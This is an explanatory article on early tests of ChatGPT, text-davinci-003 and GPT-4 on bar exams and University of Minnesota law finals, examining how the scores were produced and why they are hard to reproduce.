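# Early tests of ChatGPT on bar, law-school and other professional exams, and why they are hard to reproduce

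## The exams, the models and how an exam score is made

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks researchers were testing it and related OpenAI models on professional exams, especially in law, and three results became widely known. In late December, Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, reported that an OpenAI model had answered about half the questions correctly on a practice paper for the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. In January, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, reported that ChatGPT had averaged a C+ on four finals at the University of Minnesota Law School. In March, OpenAI launched GPT-4 with the claim that it had scored in the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam.

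These figures measure different things. Half the questions right is a raw count, a C+ is a position in a class, and the top 10% is a position among bar candidates. Each figure also came from a different model, although press reports often treated all three as news about one program.

### The Uniform Bar Examination

Each US state licenses its own lawyers, and nearly all states require applicants to pass a bar exam first. Candidates usually have seven years of higher education and some weeks of exam preparation, but about one in five still fails on the first attempt, according to Bommarito and Katz. Most states have adopted a common exam, the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), produced by the non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* (2026), 41 jurisdictions used it in 2025. The exam has three parts and is scored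 out of 400 points.

| Part | Task | Time | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 50% |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 | 30% |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical drafting tasks | 3 hours | 80 | 20% |

The written parts fill the first day and the MBE the second. In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, the sequel to the December study, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues calculate that candidates have 90 minutes for a drafting task, 30 minutes for an essay and, on average, one minute and 48 seconds for a multiple-choice question. One drafting task in July 2022 was a memo on a family-law case in which it was unclear which state's law applied. In general, no part has its own pass mark, so a strong MBE score can make up for weak essays.

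The MBE covers seven subjects, including contracts, evidence and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), with 25 questions on each. NCBE is trying out the remaining 25 questions. Every question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. The average student gets about 68%.

Most questions consist of a short invented story in which some details matter and others are there to distract. In one, paraphrased here from NCBE's *MBE Sample Test Questions* (2016), a train hits a car at an unguarded crossing, the driver sues the railroad, and the two sides dispute whether the train blew its whistle. A woman who has lived nearby for 15 years did not see the accident, but she is ready to testify that she always hears the whistle when she is at home. The candidate must decide whether the court can admit her testimony. Two of the options are "no", either because she has no first-hand knowledge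 of that day or because the law of habit applies to people and not to companies. The other two are "yes", either because her testimony shows a routine practice or because it sums up impressions she formed on the spot. The correct answer is routine practice. To choose it, a candidate has to know that a company's routine can serve as proof of what it did on a particular day, and has to see that the woman's absence from the scene does not rule out her testimony.

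NCBE converts the number of correct answers, the raw mark, to a scaled score between about 40 and 200, because no two versions of the exam are equally hard. The method, called equating, relies on a small set of old questions repeated in each new version. Case (2020) explains the logic in *Frequently Asked Questions about Scaling Written Test Scores to the MBE*. If this year's candidates do better on the repeated questions than earlier candidates did, they are a stronger group, and their scaled scores should be higher. If they do equally well on the old questions but worse on the new ones, the new version is harder, and the conversion adjusts for that. The conversion therefore differs from one version to the next, and NCBE warns that nobody can tell in advance how many correct answers a given scaled score will need. As a rough guide, Bommarito and Katz match 60% correct to a scaled score of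 about 133, half of the 266 that New York requires.

Essays need another route. Each jurisdiction's own graders mark them, often from 1 to 6, and NCBE cannot slip old essay questions into a new exam because candidates remember them too well. Instead it stretches or shifts the written marks until they have the same average and the same spread as the MBE scores of the same group. In Case's worked example the candidates' essay totals average 40 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5.2, while their MBE scores average 140 with a standard deviation of 15. A candidate with an essay total of 29 then gets

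140 + 15 × (29 − 40) ÷ 5.2 ≈ 108.

The formula needs an average and a spread from a group of candidates. A researcher who grades only a language model's essays has neither, so the conversion has to rely on an assumption. Raw essay marks also depend on the other essays being graded. According to Case, graders mark an average essay lower in a pile of excellent ones than in a pile of poor ones.

Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, pass marks ranged from 260 to 273 in Arizona. NCBE records that Alaska and Colorado had lowered theirs from 280 and 276 the month before. The range is now 260 to 270. The NextGen UBE is replacing this exam. Ten jurisdictions gave it in July 2026, and according to NCBE (2026) it yields a single score between 500 and 750. The three parts of the older exam end after February 2028. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*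 advises against directly comparing scores from the two exams, so a new model's NextGen score should not be set directly against GPT-4's score out of 400.

### Law-school finals

Law-school finals are written by the teacher of each course rather than by a national body, and they cover what that teacher taught. Of the four Minnesota exams, Taxation was entirely multiple choice, Employee Benefits was entirely essays, and Constitutional Law and Torts each had both. Nobody adjusts scores on such exams to make them comparable, and a strong answer may depend on a case or theory that came up in that class and hardly anywhere else.

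The grade usually comes from a curve, a rule for how the grades in a class must be distributed. At Minnesota, the four courses had an average of about B+, with limits on the number of As and no requirement to give any grade below B. Georgetown Law's *Grading Policy* (2020) was tighter for first-year courses. It set aside about 39% of the grades for B+ and 23% for B, and allowed at most 5% of the class a B− or worse, so a C+ there would put a student in the bottom 5%.

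At other law schools, a C+ can be an ordinary grade, so calling ChatGPT a C+ student means little without naming the school. For first-semester courses, Lincoln Memorial University's *Mandatory Grade Distribution* requires an average between 2.6 and 2.8, around a B−, and allows at most 55% of a class to get a B− or better. At least 45% must therefore get a C+ or below.

NCBE's staff, in notes printed beside Case's articles, insist that the bar exam is not graded on a curve. A curve with quotas forces somebody into the lowest grade however good the class is, whereas on an equated exam such as the bar, every candidate could pass or every candidate could fail. Bar scores from different sittings are therefore much easier to compare than law-school grades from different schools.

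### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next word is (strictly, the units are often pieces of words). Choi and colleagues give the example of "I walked to the", after which a model might assign 5% to "park" and 4% to "store", among many other words. The program picks one word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, and can produce an essay of any length this way. Models like ChatGPT are trained further using people's rankings of sample answers, which shifts them towards the kind of answer ranked highly. The model produces statements of law because its training text made those words probable, not by looking up statutes.

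The prompt is the exam question plus any instructions the researcher sends with it, such as to reply with one letter or to rank the best three options. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt starts with a handful of them. Even in a zero-shot test, the model's training data may have included similar questions or the same ones.

Temperature controls how the program picks among the probable words. At a temperature of 1, it draws them in proportion to their probabilities, so "park" comes up five times for every four times "store" does. At 0.5, the calculation squares that ratio, making it 25 to 16. At 0, the program always takes the most probable word, so the same prompt should in principle produce the same answer. Bommarito and Katz tried five temperatures between 0 and 1.

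They could do so because they used OpenAI's API, which lets a program send questions to a model and collect the replies. With an API, a researcher can fix settings such as temperature, run the same exam dozens of times and log each reply. Choi and colleagues pasted their questions into ChatGPT by hand, which is closer to what a student would do but gives much less control.

### Three models that are easy to confuse

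The December result came from text-davinci-003, which The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* dates to 28 November 2022. It was a text-completion model, which continued whatever text a developer sent it through the API. ChatGPT appeared two days later, on 30 November, as a free website built for conversation. OpenAI (2022) said at the launch that it had made ChatGPT by fine-tuning, or further training, a model in the GPT-3.5 series. Text-davinci-003 was also called GPT-3.5, so confusion between it and ChatGPT was probably unavoidable. GPT-4, a new and much stronger model, came out in March 2023. Developers had to request API access until July, when OpenAI opened it to all paying customers (*GPT-4 API general availability*).

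Even Illinois Tech Magazine, published by Katz's own university, confused ChatGPT with text-davinci-003, describing ChatGPT as its free demo version in an article about a study that had not tested ChatGPT. The two models were related but scored differently. When Katz and colleagues later gave both models and GPT-4 the same MBE practice exam, text-davinci-003 averaged 45.1%, ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%. They used an alpha version of ChatGPT, an early test release, and a preliminary version of GPT-4, so either may have differed from what the public could use.

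### From question to headline

Every score in these studies comes from the same series of steps, and a change at any step can change the score. A researcher chooses a set of questions, writes a prompt around each one and sends it to a particular version of a model. The model returns an answer. A person or a program grades the answers, then someone converts the marks to the exam's scale and compares the result with human scores.

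The model behind the December figure, text-davinci-003, soon had two scores. Bommarito and Katz ran it through 107 practice exams with varying prompts and settings, and their 50.3% came from the best combination. The 45.1% in the follow-up study is an average over all runs on a newer practice exam. Katz and colleagues point out both differences and say the proper comparison is with the first study's average of 42% to 46%. That comparison nearly eliminates the gap, so most of it came from the choice of which run to report and little from the change of exam.

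The effect of prompts is less predictable. Bommarito and Katz got their best results by having text-davinci-003 rank its top three options. Choi and colleagues tried the same method on ChatGPT and found no benefit. Of 95 multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT got 51 right when asked only for a letter, 47 with ranking and 44 when asked for its reasoning as well. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, as they acknowledge, and 95 questions are too few to tell.

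OpenAI warned that slightly rewording a prompt could turn a failure by ChatGPT into a correct answer, and that repeating the same prompt could also change the result. It also promised regular updates, so "ChatGPT" without a date does not identify a specific model. Choi and colleagues gave the date of their version as 15 December 2022.

Grading multiple-choice answers is nearly mechanical, but in under 1% of cases text-davinci-003 replied in an unexpected format, and Bommarito and Katz had to write special rules so that their program could read the chosen letter. Grading essays takes far more judgement, and it matters whether the grader knows which ones a machine wrote.

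The last step compares the score with those of human test-takers, and the result depends on which test-takers are used. Case notes that people who take the bar exam in February are consistently weaker as a group than those who take it in July. An equated score represents the same level of knowledge in either month, but it beats a larger share of the February group and so earns a higher percentile there.

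## Multiple-choice bar questions marked by a program

Bommarito and Katz finished *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* on 29 December 2022, a month after the release of text-davinci-003. Both are law professors who had worked on related tasks for two decades, and they write that they had not expected the model to do so well. They limited the test to the MBE, so a program could mark every answer against a key.

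### One paper, taken 107 times

The questions came from a commercial practice paper, which the researchers are not allowed to republish and which they thought unlikely to be in the model's training data. According to NCBE's *MBE Study Aid (PDF)*, the paper contains 210 questions from past exams, 30 on each of the seven subjects, with an answer key but no explanations. It is a collection of questions grouped by subject, although the study's abstract calls it a complete practice exam. The first NCBE practice paper to imitate a full-length MBE was a separate product with 200 questions, which NCBE (2021) had released a year earlier.

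One program extracted each question with its four options and stored the answer key separately. The results that Bommarito and Katz published with their code fit a total of 209 questions, not 210, so one question, apparently on torts, was probably lost.

A second program sent each question to the model in a separate prompt and saved the full reply. If the API returned an error, the program waited ten seconds and tried again. After a second failure, the question counted as wrong. The marking program then found the line beginning "First Choice" and compared the letter at the end with the answer key. One logged run took three and a half minutes, compared with the six hours allowed for human candidates.

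The published marking program lacks the special rules for oddly worded replies, so it would count "My first choice is (D)" as wrong. Such replies were too rare to change the score much.

Bommarito and Katz tried seven prompts:

| Prompt | What the model had to return | Prompt names the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | One letter | Yes |
| Single choice and explanation | One letter, then a reason | Yes |
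| Top two | An answer and a backup | Yes |
| Top two and explanation | An answer and a backup, then a reason | Yes |
| Top two and re-prompt | Two choices, then a pick between them in a second prompt | No |
| Rank all four | Four letters in order | No |
| Rank top three | Three letters in order | No |

The re-prompt imitates a technique many human candidates learn of striking out the weak options and then choosing among the rest. Asking for an explanation did not change the model's choices. In these prompts the model gave its letter before its reason, and because it writes one word at a time, the reason could not influence the letter.

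They also varied temperature, top p, "best of" and the maximum length of the reply, though not for every prompt. Top p removes unlikely words before the program draws one. At 0.75, the program draws only from the most probable words that together make up 75% of the probability. "Best of" makes the model write one, two or four complete replies and returns the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

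The model took the same exam 107 times. The detailed results come from the 41 runs with the prompt that worked best, in which the model ranked its top three choices. These runs produced more than 8,500 answers, but to only 209 different questions.

### Half the answers right

Bommarito and Katz report that most of the other prompts averaged between 42% and 46% correct, and that prompting the model to rank its top three answers brought it to about 50%. Guessing would give 25%, and the average student gets 68%.

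The source of the exact headline figure of 50.3% is less clear. The paper attributes it to the best prompt and settings, but in the published results the best single combination of settings reached 51.2%, and all 41 runs together averaged 49.97%. The headline figure matches the 50.27% average of the 14 runs in which the model wrote two replies and the program kept the better one. The difference is too small to matter for the conclusion, but anyone repeating the study needs to know which number to aim for.

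The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Student average | Model's first choice correct | Correct answer in top two | Correct answer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 65% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| Torts | 71% | 62% | 72% | 94% |
| Civil procedure | 59% | 52% | 63% | 79% |
| Constitutional law | 72% | 49% | 67% | 87% |
| Real property | 65% | 45% | 72% | 85% |
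| Contracts | 70% | 45% | 77% | 86% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 71% | 35% | 62% | 86% |
| All subjects | 68% | 50% | 71% | 88% |

Bommarito and Katz say that the model reached a passing rate in evidence and torts. They took 58% to 62% correct as the range that usually goes with a pass on the whole exam, and applied it to each subject. The bar exam has no pass marks for single subjects, so a candidate cannot pass a section. The press liked this result best, and ABA Journal's *AI program earned passing bar exam scores on evidence and torts* reported that a program called "ChatGPT-3.5" had passed those two sections. The study had not tested ChatGPT, which Bommarito and Katz mention only as a chatbot that OpenAI had recently released.

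With about 30 questions per subject, one question is worth more than three percentage points. The model averaged just under 19 correct answers in evidence and just under 18 in torts. If it had answered two fewer correctly in each, it would have missed the passing range in both. Bommarito and Katz consider the model level with humans in evidence because the two-point gap is within 1.5 standard errors (a measure of how far an average could be off by chance) across their runs. But repeated runs on the same questions can only show how much the model's answers vary, not how it would do on 30 other evidence questions.

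The pattern across subjects changed when Katz and colleagues gave the same model a different exam in 2023. It scored lower overall, but criminal law was its second-best subject and evidence was no better than average. The 35% score is therefore weak evidence that the model knew little criminal law.

The student figures are approximate too. Katz and colleagues compare GPT-4 with exactly the same subject averages, although they used a different set of questions, so these must be NCBE's general averages and not the marks of people who answered either set. If the 2022 questions were unusually easy or hard, the 18-point gap between the model and the students is off by an unknown amount.

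### Second and third choices

Bommarito and Katz considered two explanations for why the model got half the questions wrong. It might have lacked the legal knowledge, because the material was missing from its training data or had been lost during training, or the deliberately confusing questions might have caused the errors. They reasoned that if the model lacked the knowledge, its ranking of the answer options would have little relation to which one was right. If its second or third choice was often correct, the design of the questions was the more likely cause.

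The correct answer was among the model's first two choices 71% of the time and among its first three 88%, compared with 50% and 75% for random ranking. Bommarito and Katz conclude that the results confirm the model's "general understanding of the legal domain".

That comparison makes the ranking look more informative than it is, because both figures already include the model's correct first choices. Suppose a model gets half its first choices right and puts the other three options in random order. Its second choice will be correct in a third of the remaining cases, so it will reach 50 + 50 ÷ 3 ≈ 67% with two choices and about 83% with three. Text-davinci-003 scored only about four points higher than that, or nine questions on this exam. This suggests a little knowledge beyond the first choice, but with so few questions luck may have played a part.

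The accuracy of the model's second choices also varied widely by subject. In contracts, when the first choice was wrong, the second was right 59% of the time, far more than the 33% expected from guessing. This fits Bommarito and Katz's view that the model often narrowed the options down to two and then picked the wrong one. In torts, though, the second choice was right in only 27% of such cases, and in civil procedure in 22%, both worse than guessing. Each of these rates is based on fewer than 20 questions, so they may well not hold up on another exam. Still, it is odd that the model's second choices were of no use in torts, one of the two subjects it supposedly passed.

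Even a good ranking would not show that a model knows the legal rule, because it can often reject an option without that knowledge, for example when the wording fits the question badly. Bommarito and Katz also point out that the model's top two choices beat the student average in five of the seven subjects. This comparison is unfair to the students, who had only one choice.

The model's explanations give a different view of its understanding than its answers do. On the question about the train whistle, a public sample that was not part of the test, it ranked the correct option first, which was that the neighbour's testimony is admissible as evidence of a routine practice. Asked to explain, it in effect repeated all four options as though each were true. It wrote that the testimony was admissible for that reason and also as a summary of her impressions on the spot. It then wrote that the testimony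 was not admissible, because she had no first-hand knowledge, and that the rule on habit applied only to people.

Bommarito and Katz blame the wording of the question, which asks whether the testimony is admissible but offers four statements to choose from instead of yes or no. They suggest that the model might do better if asked which statement was true. They may be right, but a law student who wrote this explanation would seem not to have understood the rule, and a program that checks only the letter would still have given full credit.

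### Prompt and settings

The abstract says that both the choice of prompt and the tuning of the settings improved the model's performance. Within the best prompt, the settings made hardly any difference:

| Setting | Value | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 5 | 49.9% |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 18 | 50.2% |
| Temperature | 1 | 18 | 49.8% |
| Top p | 0.75 | 20 | 50.2% |
| Top p | 1 | 21 | 49.7% |
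| Best of | 1 | 15 | 49.5% |
| Best of | 2 | 14 | 50.3% |
| Best of | 4 | 12 | 50.2% |

Each question on this exam is worth about half a percentage point, so the best temperature beat the worst by less than one question. The five runs at temperature 0 should in principle have been identical, but their scores ranged from about 103 to 106 correct answers. A difference of one or two questions between settings is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

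The range is somewhat wider across combinations of settings. The lowest average, 48.0%, came from the most random combination, with a temperature of 1, no words removed and only one reply. The highest was the 51.2% mentioned above. The gap is about seven questions, but it compares the best and worst of 16 combinations, and each of those two had only three runs. Full randomness may do slight harm. Bommarito and Katz call most of the differences trivial, although they also report that the model did better with a little randomness and when it had at least two replies to choose from. The 41 runs offer almost no support for the benefit of a little randomness, since a temperature of 0.5 beat 0 by a third of a point.

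The prompt mattered much more, raising the score from 42–46% to 50%, or 8 to 17 more correct answers on the same exam. Bommarito and Katz could not say why, because OpenAI gave them no access to the model's internals. They guess that ranking the options combined rejecting bad ones with recalling the law for those that remained.

The ranking itself may not have caused the improvement. The first four prompts also began with different words and named the subject of the question, so they differed from the best prompt in several ways. The closest comparison is the prompt for ranking all four options, which differs from the best prompt only by a line for a fourth choice. It did not bring the same improvement. If ranking helps a model reason about the options, it is hard to see why adding a fourth choice would remove the benefit.

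Selection could account for part of the gain. Bommarito and Katz tried seven prompts on one exam and reported the best prompt's score on that same exam. Luck usually inflates the best score a little, so the chosen prompt tends to score lower on new questions. It would have been more reliable to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its score on another.

### The failed attempt at extra training

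Bommarito and Katz also tried to improve the model by fine-tuning it on 200 simulated bar questions that were not in the test. They trained six versions, some with answer explanations and some without, and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. All six did significantly worse than the original text-davinci-003. The researchers gave up, citing a shortage of good training questions. They also noticed that fine-tuning had halved the amount of text the model could handle, and suspected this might be connected with the decline.

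A simpler explanation is that they had probably fine-tuned a different model. OpenAI's API does not seem to have allowed customers to fine-tune text-davinci-003. A user who tried to do so posted the error message on the company's developer forum, in *Error when trying to fine tune divinci-003*. According to the message, the model had to be ada, babbage, curie or davinci, or a version the customer had already made from one of these. Another thread, *Fine-Tuning the models*, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes those four as the original models, without the instruction-following training that text-davinci-003 had received.

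The halved text limit fits this explanation. In a third thread, *Just noticed this on fine-tuning (May explain a lot)*, a user points out that fine-tuning ran on the original davinci, which could handle 2,048 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) rather than 4,096. Unless OpenAI had given Bommarito and Katz special access, which they do not mention, they compared text-davinci-003 with six retrained copies of an older and weaker model. The poor results would then not show whether practice questions could have helped text-davinci-003.

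### The forecast

The paper ends by predicting that a language model would pass the MBE within 0 to 18 months. It bases this mainly on the speed of recent progress. With the same prompt and settings, the older text-davinci-001 got 33.8% right, while the smaller ada and curie models did no better than guessing. GPT-2, from 2019, could not follow the instructions.

The score had risen by 16.5 points from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-003. Another rise of that size would take the next model to about 67%, above the passing range and close to the student average. Bommarito and Katz acknowledged that such growth could continue for at most one more generation of models, but their forecast required only one. They had also heard encouraging anecdotes about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Katz stood by the forecast when he spoke to Illinois Tech Magazine, and he extended it to the whole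 bar exam.

The prediction that a model would pass within 18 months came true within eleven weeks. On 15 March 2023, Katz and colleagues announced that GPT-4 had passed. Its 75.7% on the MBE was well above what another improvement as large as the previous one would have given. The 18-month limit turned out to be far too cautious, though it had seemed bold for a model that was still getting half the questions wrong.

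Later models have scored much higher. In Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 multistate bar questions correctly. Descrybe ran the test itself while launching a rival legal AI system, so it had no reason to overstate the other three models' scores. It also scored the legal reasoning behind each answer, which the 2022 marking program did not.

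## Law-school finals graded alongside students

ChatGPT came out just before the autumn 2022 finals at the University of Minnesota Law School. Professors there were emailing each other about it when one of them, Jonathan Choi, proposed testing it on their exams, according to Nelson's *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*. Kristin Hickman, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz joined him. Essays need a human grader, and the study used graders who were about to start marking anyway. The four posted their results on 25 January 2023. The *Journal of Legal Education* printed them in a volume dated 2022, so citations to either year refer to the same study.

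### An extra paper in each pile

The four exams, in Constitutional Law, Employee Benefits, Taxation and Torts, had 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions between them. Choi put the questions to the 15 December version of ChatGPT and formatted the answers to look like a student's exam. He shuffled these papers in with the students' papers, and his three colleagues graded them all in the usual way, without knowing which came from ChatGPT. They then took out the ChatGPT papers and recalculated the curve before settling the students' grades, so the experiment did not affect those grades.

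Unlike the other exams, Taxation did not need blind grading, because it was entirely multiple choice and its fixed answer key left no room for grader bias. To keep the questions confidential, the Taxation professor also ran them through ChatGPT personally, using the standard prompts.

The blinding was imperfect for the essays. Two graders reportedly guessed which papers were ChatGPT's. This is plausible because ChatGPT made no typos or grammatical errors, and its essays were tidier than most people's in a timed exam. Choi and colleagues call the writing perhaps suspiciously good. A grader who suspected that a paper was ChatGPT's could have marked it too kindly or too harshly, and the results don't show which.

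Choi used the same set of prompts throughout, without tailoring them to individual questions. After pasting in the question, he added a short style instruction: "Academic tone. Concise writing, postgraduate level." Where an exam had a word limit, he gave a range, because ChatGPT did not keep to exact targets and sometimes wrote far too little when given only a maximum. For long essays he first asked for an introduction and a table of contents, and then for each section in turn. When a question was so long that the model risked losing track of the facts, he had it summarise them first, which lost some detail.

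ChatGPT was already notorious for inventing court cases. For Constitutional Law, the only exam that required citations, Choi and colleagues instructed it to refer to relevant cases and not to fabricate any. For Employee Benefits, they asked it to cite sections of ERISA, the federal law on employers' pension and health plans, with the same warning. They found few fabrications in the answers and think the instruction may have helped, as may the large amount written about constitutional cases.

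These prompts were chosen after some early experiments with wording, so they were better than a first attempt. But a determined student could have done much more, such as preparing prompts for a particular course or asking for short paragraphs on single issues and then editing them, so the experiment tested ChatGPT with almost no human help.

### Passing from the bottom of the class

| Course | Format | Multiple choice correct | Grade | Rank |
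|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | Multiple choice and essays | 21 of 25 | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | Essays | None set | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | Multiple choice | 24 of 60 | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | Multiple choice and essays | 6 of 10 | C− | 75th of 75 |

On the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3.0 and a C+ 2.33, these four grades average about 2.25, so the C+ in the headlines is slightly rounded up. An average of 2.6 or below puts a Minnesota student on academic probation, but the same grades throughout law school would be enough for a degree. Choi and colleagues report both facts, while the press mostly reported that ChatGPT had passed. Hickman, who thought the word "passed" needed care, told Nelson that a real student with a C+ average would have to attend one-to-one counselling, and said that ChatGPT had done "acceptably but not well".

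ChatGPT's class ranks look worse than its grades. It finished ahead of four students in Constitutional Law, one in Employee Benefits, one in Taxation and none in Torts. It still passed because Minnesota's professors rarely give a D or an F. The curve did not require any grade below a B, so even a paper near the bottom of a class of 40 could get a B. The two C− grades are more informative because no quota required them, so the professors must have thought those papers clearly weaker than the rest.

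The other students were also strong. Minnesota ranked 21st among US law schools at the time, and 99% of its 2022 graduates passed the bar exam on their first attempt, the second-highest rate in the country. The score that came last in that Torts class might have ranked respectably at another school, but the study cannot show where.

ChatGPT ranked lower against the students on multiple choice, where it averaged the 7th percentile, than on essays, where it averaged the 17th. Its raw marks are hard to interpret without the students' marks. In Constitutional Law, it answered 84% of the 25 multiple-choice questions correctly, which would be an excellent score on the multistate bar exam. But because its multiple-choice average over three exams was the 7th percentile, it can have ranked no higher than about the 22nd on any one of them. At least three-quarters of the Constitutional Law class therefore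 did as well or better on the same questions.

ChatGPT could average the 17th percentile on essays and still come last in Torts because averaging percentiles hides very bad answers. An essay that comes last gets a percentile near zero whether it narrowly missed the next-worst mark or earned almost nothing, and ChatGPT wrote some that earned almost nothing. When the essays are scored in points, one such essay can greatly lower the total for the whole exam.

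Mathematical questions account for much of ChatGPT's low score in Taxation. It got 8 of the 29 questions that needed mathematical reasoning right, about one more than guessing would give. It got 16 of the other 31 right, twice what guessing would give, though some of these contained numbers that required no calculation. At that rate, it would have answered about 15 of the mathematical questions correctly and scored 31 out of 60 instead of 24. ChatGPT also tended to do better on legal rules that are much the same everywhere than on those that vary by jurisdiction, as one would expect from a model trained on a large amount of general text, where a uniform rule appears repeatedly in the same form.

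### A good answer and a bad one

ChatGPT did some of its best and some of its worst writing on the Employee Benefits exam. It gave a good explanation of ERISA's preemption provision, which determines when the federal law displaces state law and is notoriously hard to explain. It included the specific words of the statute and the Supreme Court cases that interpret them. It also beat the class average on a short question about the technical rules for transactions that a benefit plan may not enter into. It stated rules as well in this specialised subject as in torts. The professors had reason to be surprised by this, since the training text probably contains much less about employee benefits.

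A long essay question on the same exam covered the remedies available under ERISA. ChatGPT never discussed the main issue, which was whether the law allowed the desired remedy at all. Instead, it wrote about other ERISA claims unrelated to the facts and a state-law claim well outside the course. On another question, about a worker's right to stay in an employer's health plan, it missed the fairly easy point that the employer was too small for the rule to apply.

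Choi and colleagues found the same weakness on the other exams. Law-school essay questions usually tell a long story and expect students to work out which legal problems it raises. On one such question in Constitutional Law, ChatGPT clearly identified only one of five issues. It also tended to state rules without applying them to the facts. In Torts, it correctly wrote that liability depended on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but it did not examine whether the facts showed that he had. The Torts paper came last despite its neat structure. ChatGPT's answer to a question on product liability went through three possible claims and two kinds of damages before reaching the question the professor had asked, which was whether the court should dismiss the case.

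ChatGPT sometimes refused to say which reading of the facts was most plausible, a judgment for which law professors award many of their points. Choi and colleagues suspect that the cause was OpenAI's training, which used human ratings to make the model polite and careful and to discourage strong pronouncements.

ChatGPT lost some points for reasons that had less to do with legal ability. The Constitutional Law course covered federalism and the separation of powers, but ChatGPT kept raising due process and the government's power to take property, which are large topics in most such courses but were absent from this one. When Choi gave it only the names of the cases taught in class, it relied heavily on a different case with the same name as one of them. A Torts question asked for criticism of cases from the standpoint of law and economics, and ChatGPT mentioned economics without using any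 of the standard ideas, such as placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The students had spent a semester learning what their professor wanted, while ChatGPT had a paragraph of instructions, so the gap between their scores reflects both legal ability and familiarity with the course.

The essay grades also depend on the grader. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how law exams are marked, describes a 1968 experiment in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. Suppose the lower figure applied at Minnesota and one professor placed a paper two standard deviations below the class average, in the bottom 2% or so. A second professor would on average place it only about 1.2 below, in the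 bottom 12%. Another grader could therefore easily change ChatGPT's exact rank, although it would probably stay low. *SoK* also reports that grades rise with length and legal jargon. ChatGPT had no trouble with jargon, so its essay marks may partly reflect its style.

### Three ways to ask for a letter

For the multiple-choice questions, Choi and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked only for a letter. The second asked for a chain of reasoning and a letter (chain-of-thought prompting). The third asked the model to rank its top three options, as in the bar-exam study by Bommarito and Katz.

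| Prompt | Constitutional Law | Taxation | Torts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 21 of 25 | 24 of 60 | 6 of 10 | 51 of 95 |
| Letter with reasoning | 21 of 25 | 18 of 60 | 5 of 10 | 44 of 95 |
| Top three ranked | 20 of 25 | 21 of 60 | 6 of 10 | 47 of 95 |

Asking for the letter alone scored highest, but the evidence that it is a better prompt is weak. By the researchers' own test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was about 14% for the reasoning prompt and 26% for the ranking prompt. Nearly all of the difference came from Taxation. On the other two exams, the three prompts never differed by more than one question. Taxation was also the exam where ChatGPT's score was closest to what guessing would produce, and when someone guesses on 29 questions, chance often moves the score by two or three. The scoring rules also made a small difference. With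 the ranking prompt, ChatGPT kept answering that every option in one tax question was correct, however often Choi's team asked again, and they marked it wrong.

The study therefore failed to confirm that ranking helps, though it did not show that ranking is useless. Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differed from earlier ones. Chain-of-thought prompting had helped on medical exams, which may require a different kind of reasoning. Ranking had helped text-davinci-003, which was not the model they were testing. The earlier results may also have been luck, because the earlier researchers had tried several prompts and reported the best one.

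The last explanation seems the most likely for ranking, because Bommarito and Katz had tried seven prompts on a single exam. But the Minnesota study has a mild form of the same problem, because it compared three prompts on its own exams and then used the best one for ChatGPT's grades. This probably did little harm, since most people would have tried asking for the letter of the answer first, and ChatGPT's rank in Taxation could have dropped by only one place.

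The paper's description of the reasoning prompt doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT gave its letter answer before its reasons. If it did, the test can't show whether reasoning helps, and the same is true of the explanations in the bar-exam study. The order matters much less with newer models, because they work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that varying the prompt made no meaningful difference for eight such models on the Law School Admission Test.

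GPT-4 came between the two, and its results depended heavily on the prompts. In a follow-up experiment at Minnesota, which TaxProf Blog quotes, GPT-4 performed like a mediocre student with basic prompts. With the best prompts, it outperformed the average student, even the average student who had help from AI. Choi had earlier told Nelson that he expected a person and a chatbot together to do best for the immediate future.

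### The same experiment at Maryland

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have been testing OpenAI's models on their own finals since 2023, the longest series of such tests.

| Model | When | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Paper of May 2023 | B, B, B−, C, C, C− |
| GPT-4-turbo | Autumn 2023 | Between B+ and D |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | A+, A+, A+, A, A−, B+, B+, B |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | A+, A+, A, A, A, A−, A−, B+ |

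GPT-4 earned Bs in Tax and Partnership Tax, a B− in Property, Cs in Constitutional Law and in Law and Economics, and a C− in Criminal Law, according to the title of the GPT-4 paper, which the newsletter lawyer ex machina lists in full. The grades average about 2.4, or roughly a C+. OpenAI had announced two months earlier that GPT-4 was in the top 10% on the bar exam.

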